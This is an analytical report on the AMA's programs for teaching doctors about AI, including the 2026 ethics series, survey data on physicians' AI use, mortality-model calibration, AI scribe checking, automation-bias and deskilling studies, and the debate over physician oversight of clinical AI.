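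Evidence from similar courses is limited. *Preparing healthcare leaders of the digital age* (2024) describes an elective at Dartmouth's medical school that ran from September 2022 to March 2023. Ten first-year students took it. In each of four subjects, such as cardiology, they discussed a research paper, watched a live demonstration of its code and met someone who had worked on the study. Their confidence in their own knowledge rose, which is encouraging. But they were volunteers, and greater confidence does not necessarily mean they became more competent.

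A German study from May 2025, *Novel Blended Learning on Artificial Intelligence for Medical Students*, evaluated a five-day elective in which AI was one of five modules by interviewing students in small groups afterward. Interviews are a sensible way to learn what students found useful or confusing, but they can't show how much students learned without a measurement beforehand or a comparison group.

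In *Exploring Applications of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Clinical Care*, Agarwal, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2025) introduced another online module for students. They wrote that freely available modules on AI's applications and implications were lacking, although the AMA had finished its series the year before. They may not have known of the series, or may have thought it did not meet the need.

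A better study would not be very hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign residents to take the course now or later, then give both groups realistic cases in which the software is sometimes wrong. They would count how often residents accept the software's bad advice and how often they reject its good advice. A harder study would follow residents' decisions with real patients. In 2019 the House of Delegates encouraged research on learning and clinical outcomes, and the AMA's own course would be an obvious place to do it.

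In the 2024 podcast, Lomis said that most AI teaching so far consisted of electives, and that schools should teach the subject in required courses on evidence-based medicine, clinical reasoning and communication. She would also raise it when students learn to write notes, because careless records become training data for future tools. Smith's *How health care AI could help train tomorrow's physicians* describes a webinar in which Cornelius James, who leads DATA-MD, made a similar case. James added that a National Board of Medical Examiners exam on how health systems work includes questions about AI. Students tend to study what examiners test, so a few such questions may do more to get them to learn about AI than another elective would.

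### AI as a way to teach medicine

ChangeMedEd also works on using AI to train doctors in any subject, from communication to surgery. Lomis, Jeffries, Palatta and four co-authors had already distinguished this use of AI from teaching doctors about AI in *Artificial Intelligence for Health Professions Educators* (2021), a call to action for the National Academy of Medicine. They argued that all health professionals needed basic training in AI, and that teachers could use AI to reduce paperwork and adapt instruction to each learner. They answered the complaint about crowded timetables by suggesting that software could hold some of the knowledge that students now memorize, which would free up time.

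In their 2021 paper, Lomis and colleagues described AI as a set of narrow tools, each built for one task. That description has become dated since ChatGPT appeared the following year, but the introductory series still largely reflects it. Their warning about systems that continue to learn after doctors start using them has held up better. They compared such a system to a surgical instrument that changes shape in the surgeon's hand.

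In September 2023 the AMA published *Advancing AI in medical education through ethics, evidence and equity*, which sets out separate duties for the developers of AI teaching tools, the administrators who buy them and the teachers who use them. Developers should start from a real educational need and watch for bias. Administrators must keep control of serious decisions, such as whether a student advances or has to repeat training. Teachers must be able to raise concerns and, where necessary, override the software. They should also look for evidence that it has improved learning among students like their own. The AMA has not published evidence that its introductory course would meet this demanding standard. A short free course can do much less damage than software that grades students, but the AMA could reasonably apply the same test to both.

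*The Medical Educator's Guide to Projects Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Learning Analytics* (Lomis, March 2025) applies these ideas to project planning. It tells teachers to define the problem before they choose the technology, because vendors will arrive with a "shiny thing" that needs a use. It covers costs that a dean might miss, such as connecting a tool to hospital records and monitoring it for years afterward. It also describes a model that seemed to judge the severity of illness from chest X-rays. The model was relying on patients' position, because sicker patients have their X-rays taken lying down, so its results gave doctors no new information. Lomis calls this label leakage, though many machine-learning researchers would call it a shortcut and keep "leakage" for cases where the answer itself gets into the data.

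In the guide, Lomis suggests that a program could assess a student's note about a patient by comparing it with the diagnosis and procedure codes that the supervising physician entered. This deserves more caution because, although such codes are plentiful and easy to obtain, doctors enter them partly for billing, and the supervisor may be wrong. A student who noticed something that the supervisor missed could lose marks for it.

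The larger aim is precision education, which uses data about each learner to adjust what that person studies and practices. In an example Lomis gave in the podcast, software reads the notes a resident writes about patients, records which conditions the resident has seen, and shows the gaps on a dashboard. The program can then steer the resident toward patients with conditions the resident hasn't seen and suggest something to read in the meantime. This would address a weakness of residency, which is that what a doctor learns depends partly on which patients happen to come in.

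Lomis (2026) reports in *Looking for trouble* that the AMA chose 11 projects to develop the idea and is giving each $1.1 million over four years, about $12 million in all. More than 80 institutions are taking part, including the ACGME and the American Board of Medical Specialties. Some projects will assess communication and clinical reasoning at work, and others will study the skills that rural practice requires. The teams also hope to link training to patients' outcomes, which AI courses have rarely attempted. The projects are too new to have results.

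Lomis's team asked applicants to disclose their worries, and in March 2026 the AMA brought the grantees to Chicago to list the risks and plan for them. Students, residents and practicing physicians ran a session on what it might be like to train under such a system. Lomis's main fear is that learners will experience constant data collection as a "surveillance state". This fear is reasonable, because a resident who thinks that software is scoring every note may write notes to score well, or avoid the difficult cases from which she would learn most.

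*Demystifying AI* raises related concerns about privacy, bias and opaque algorithms, and lists predicting which trainees are at risk as one possible use of AI. If 2 percent of residents are in trouble, a tool as accurate as the one in the two-clinic illustration would be wrong about roughly five of every six residents it flags. The AMA's rule that administrators must make the serious decisions protects wrongly flagged residents only if the administrators know how often the flags are wrong.

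## The 2026 ethics course for practicing physicians

Changes to medical school curricula don't reach doctors who have already graduated. The median respondent to the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* had been in practice for 20 years after residency, and had therefore finished training long before most of today's AI tools existed. In early 2025 the AMA was still recommending that these doctors take an introductory course designed for medical students. That November its House of Delegates told it to support continuing education on AI for the current workforce, and in August 2026 the AMA announced a course on the ethics of using AI in practice.

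### How many physicians use AI, and what training they want

The AMA surveyed 1,692 US physicians between January 15 and February 2, 2026. Among those who answered the question about use, 72 percent said they use AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48 percent in 2024 and 38 percent in 2023. The AMA's headline figure is 81 percent, but that includes 9 percent who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offers. The AMA also lengthened its list of tasks from 15 to 17 and began counting some partly completed questionnaires, but those changes probably explain only a little of the rise.

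| Task | Physicians using AI for it, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Documenting billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summarizing patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Drafting replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

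Most of these tasks involve reading and writing rather than diagnosis. Errors in them can still harm patients, since a doctor who relies on a faulty summary of the research may choose the wrong treatment.

Of the respondents, 27 percent had received no training in AI from any source, and only 11 percent of the rest had received "a lot". Employers were the most common source of training. About 92 percent wanted more. When they could choose several formats, fewer chose an online continuing-education course (40 percent) than training as part of learning their electronic records system (49 percent) or training on the job (46 percent). Only 14 percent wanted AI companies to teach them. When the AMA asked which two things would most help them evaluate or introduce a tool, 33 percent chose clinical evidence for the tool and 19 percent chose courses, podcasts or conferences.

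### The Ethical AI Use in Medicine Series

The AMA developed its four-module series with the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which builds and tests new technology within Duke University's health system, and the Health AI Partnership, a group of health care organizations that share advice on adopting AI. The AMA announced the series on August 26, according to Almanac's *AMA Introduces Ethical AI Use in Medicine Series* (2026). The modules are optional, carry CME credit and are available on AMA Ed Hub.

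The AMA says the series is based on its Code of Medical Ethics, whose opening principles it describes as standards of conduct, not laws. In its announcement, the AMA does not match the modules to particular parts of the Code, but the main connections are fairly clear.

The clinical practice toolkit gives physicians a framework for assessing, introducing and monitoring an AI tool. The most relevant part of the AMA's Code is Opinion 1.2.11, *Ethically Sound Innovation in Medical Practice* (2022), which covers implementing new technologies as well as inventing them. Under this opinion, physicians should share good and bad results with their peers. The profession and health care institutions should make sure that new technologies are scientifically sound, that the physicians who adopt them have the relevant knowledge and skills, and that there is professional oversight. A doctor who notices that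 a tool keeps missing the same kind of patient therefore has a duty to tell others, even if she stops using it.

The module on clinical decision-making uses realistic scenarios in which AI informs care. It draws on the duty to provide competent care and on the rules for informed consent. If software recommends surgery for a patient's back pain and the surgeon agrees, she still needs to explain the alternatives and their risks. She also needs clinical reasons for the recommendation, beyond the software's output, before she asks for consent.

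Each of the other two modules is a "decision simulator" that takes a physician step by step through using one kind of tool. One covers tools for predicting death, and the other covers tools for writing notes. Summarizing research, the most common use in the AMA's survey, is not the stated subject of any of the four modules.

### Telling a family about a predicted risk of death

A mortality model estimates the probability that a patient will die within a set period, such as 30 days or a year. *Ethics and AI in Healthcare* (DeCamp, 2025) gives palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering in serious illness, as one setting for these predictions. Many hospitals are already introducing mortality scores, according to *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults*.

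The AMA's simulator covers how to communicate risk, how to watch for bias and how much to rely on the model. All of these depend on calibration, the degree to which a model's percentages match what actually happens. Suppose a hospital looks back at 200 patients to whom a model gave a 30 percent risk of death within 30 days, and finds that 36 of them, or 18 percent, died. If the model were well calibrated, about 60 would have died, so it overstated the risk by two-thirds. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with a true risk of 30 percent, the number of deaths would usually fall between about 47 and 73.

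The model may still be useful even though its percentages are too high, because it could be ranking patients correctly, with higher scores for those more likely to die. A palliative care team can use the ranking to decide whom to see first, but a family weighing treatment against its burdens needs the percentage to be about right.

An 80-year-old woman with pneumonia and a score of 30 percent may be too ill to speak for herself, leaving her son to decide whether she should go on a ventilator. A doctor who only repeats the score will tell him that three in ten patients like his mother die, but one who knows the hospital's own results can say that, of 100 patients with her score, about 18 died within a month and 82 lived, and that nobody can tell which group she will be in. Some families would refuse a ventilator after hearing the higher figure but accept a trial of it after hearing the lower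 one. If the woman has always said that she would not want to live in a nursing home, her chance of going home matters more than either number, and the doctor will have to estimate it another way because the model predicts only death.

The corrected figure is an average that could combine 100 patients from nursing homes, of whom 26 died, with 100 others, of whom 10 died. It also reflects the care those patients received. Doctors who saw a high score may have watched a patient more closely and saved her, which would make an accurate warning look exaggerated. More disturbingly, a family may stop treatment because of a high score, and the patient's death then counts as a correct prediction. The hospital also cannot assume that the model overstates a 10 percent risk and a 60 percent risk by the same proportion, so it has to check each range of scores separately.

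The duties here are to be honest, to give accurate information to whoever is deciding, and to respect the patient's own values when a relative decides for her. Honesty includes telling the son how uncertain the estimate is, and probably also that software produced it if the doctor relies on it heavily.

Mahendraker's *From Algorithm to Action* examines how clinicians at one referral hospital use mortality predictions. The clinicians found conversations about these predictions emotionally difficult, and structured methods for delivering serious news helped. The study favors reassessing a patient's risk over time instead of relying on a single score. In the woman's case, the doctor and the son might agree to try the ventilator for three days and then talk again, which would make the first estimate less important.

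### Consent, checking and correction with an AI scribe

An ambient scribe is software that records a visit and drafts the doctor's note. The AMA's simulator on scribes, which was on Ed Hub by July 2026, emphasizes that physicians should be open with patients and check the draft. The relevant duties are to protect privacy, be honest and keep accurate records.

Doctors have to get consent before the recording starts. TMLT, a malpractice insurer in Texas, suggests asking whether patients know that AI is recording and processing the conversation, whether they understand how the system will use their information, and whether they have had a chance to opt out. A sign in the waiting room does little to inform patients or give them that chance. Patients also can't freely refuse if the doctor has no other way to get the note written. *AI Scribe Risk Mitigation Checklist for Practices and Clinicians*,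 from The Doctors Company, another malpractice insurer, cites recent class-action lawsuits as a reason to take consent seriously.

The physician should then check the draft while she still remembers the visit. Suppose a patient says she stopped taking a blood thinner last month, and the draft lists it among her current drugs. Skimming for odd wording won't reveal the mistake, because the sentence reads well. The physician has to compare the draft with what she heard, paying most attention to drugs, doses, allergies, the word "not", and examination findings that nobody mentioned aloud. Omissions are harder to catch than inventions because there is nothing on the page to notice. Jotting down two or three essential points before opening the draft can help.

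If the doctor finds an error after signing, she should add a dated correction so that later readers can see what changed. She should also tell any colleague who may have acted on the wrong version, and the patient if the error affected their care. She should report a pattern of similar errors to whoever runs the system, since other doctors will be getting them as well.

Patients may have little power to check the software themselves. In one of the first rulings on patients' access to exam-room audio, a Washington judge treated the audio as administrative material, much like handwritten notes, and found that patients have no right to it, according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. A patient who disputes a note may therefore be unable to prove what she said, so the doctor's own check matters more.

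ChatCME's *AI Assistants Are Changing What Counts as Clinical Judgment* (2026) argues that AI scribes are turning into assistants that search the patient's history and the medical literature and suggest possible diagnoses. ChatCME sells services to course providers, so it has an interest in finding gaps in courses, but the point is a good one. A doctor can check a note against her memory of the visit, but to check a suggested diagnosis she has to examine the evidence behind it.

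### What the institution has to decide

In 2025, the AMA released a separate governance toolkit for health systems, which it developed with the consulting firm Manatt Health. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* describes the toolkit's eight steps, which range from making an executive accountable through evaluating vendors to preparing staff for new tools. The toolkit includes worksheets and sample policies, and physicians can earn CME credit for it.

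Under the toolkit, the health system decides many questions that an ethics course might seem to put to each doctor, including which AI tools staff may use and for what. For example, it might allow AI to draft marketing materials but forbid anyone to enter patients' health information into a public chatbot. It also sets rules on transparency and on how long to keep information, and arranges training for everyone who uses AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems* also lists oversight and accountability among the system's responsibilities. The individual doctor still has to decide whether a tool's output fits the patient, what to tell the patient, and whether to sign the note.

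The calibration example shows why this division is sensible. A doctor who sees two patients a month with a 30 percent score would need more than eight years to see 200 of them, and she would probably never notice that fewer were dying than the score predicted. A hospital could check its records in an afternoon. Training can teach her to ask whether anyone has done this check, but only the institution can do it reliably.

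Doctors in solo practice, about 11 percent of the AMA's respondents, have no such institution to support them, so they depend on vendors, regulators and published studies. The AMA's clinical practice toolkit may help them most, although it can't supply data.

### Whether trained physicians catch AI's mistakes

Both the course and the AMA's wider policy are based on the assumption that a trained physician can supervise AI. Evidence of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong) and of deskilling (the loss of skill that Wachter warned about) counts against relying too heavily on this assumption.

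*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group averaged 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the other half.

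The result suggests that a short course won't solve the problem, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. It is also unusual for advice to be wrong in half the cases, and written cases leave out the patient, who might say something that exposes the mistake.

The best-known study of deskilling, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined four Polish centers that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. It compared colonoscopies from before and after the centers introduced AI, including only those that experienced doctors performed without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients beforehand and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterward. A drop of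 six percentage points within a few months is large enough to take seriously, but the researchers did not assign procedures at random, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads may explain some of it.

In the AMA's survey, 70 percent of physicians were somewhat or very concerned that current students and residents would lose skills, but only 28 percent were as concerned about themselves. The doctors in the Polish study were not beginners, which suggests that some of this confidence is misplaced.

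The AMA announced its series without evidence that it makes physicians better at rejecting wrong advice. Reminding physicians to be careful may not be enough. It might help more to give them practice cases that contain wrong advice, like those suggested above for testing the introductory course, and then show them which errors they accepted.

### The dispute over physician oversight

The AMA holds that AI should assist physicians and never decide alone. When the House of Delegates adopted its June 2026 policies, the AMA argued that patients deserve decisions guided by a physician who understands their individual needs, and that someone must be accountable for those decisions. Both arguments have merit. A physician can learn that a patient lives alone or fears surgery more than death, which may not be in the record. A patient who is harmed can also complain about a physician to a licensing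 board.

In August the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework that presents human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of technology as physicians' lasting responsibilities. The same week, *JAMA*, which the AMA publishes, ran an opinion piece arguing nearly the opposite. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Owens (2026) reports the piece's claims that generative AI already matches or beats doctors at five cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and choosing treatments, and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse. Former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for some real medical work by 2030.

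A physician's review of software recommendations can do harm. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 900 are right. A physician reviews them all, catches 40 of the 100 errors and overrules 60 of the 900 correct recommendations. Now 880 decisions are right, 20 fewer than without her review. To break even, she would have to be nine times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one, or 99 times as likely if the software were right 99 percent of the time. Better software therefore makes useful review harder, and long stretches without errors also make it harder to stay alert.

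Some mistakes are worse than others, but the example counts them all equally. If the 40 errors she caught would have killed people and the 60 she introduced meant unnecessary blood tests, her review was worthwhile. But the benefit of review has to be shown for each use. Until then, a rule that a physician must approve everything can give false assurance. A hospital may skip its own checks because a doctor signs off, and the doctor may sign off because she assumes the hospital has checked.

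John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied to the piece by asking whether performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine, which Whyte called "an art". Whyte also doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. These are fair points about what patients value, but they don't address the claim about outcomes. Only trials that compare AI alone, physicians alone and the two together on each task could test that claim.

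The best argument for physician oversight of AI is narrower than the AMA's. Physicians contribute most when they know something the software does not, such as what a patient wants or what an examination revealed, and least when they reread the same data and trust their instincts. Regulators may soon have to distinguish between these situations. According to Owens, the Food and Drug Administration has suggested assessing generative AI devices much as the profession evaluates physicians, and Utah is poised to allow autonomous AI care before anyone has settled who is liable for its errors.
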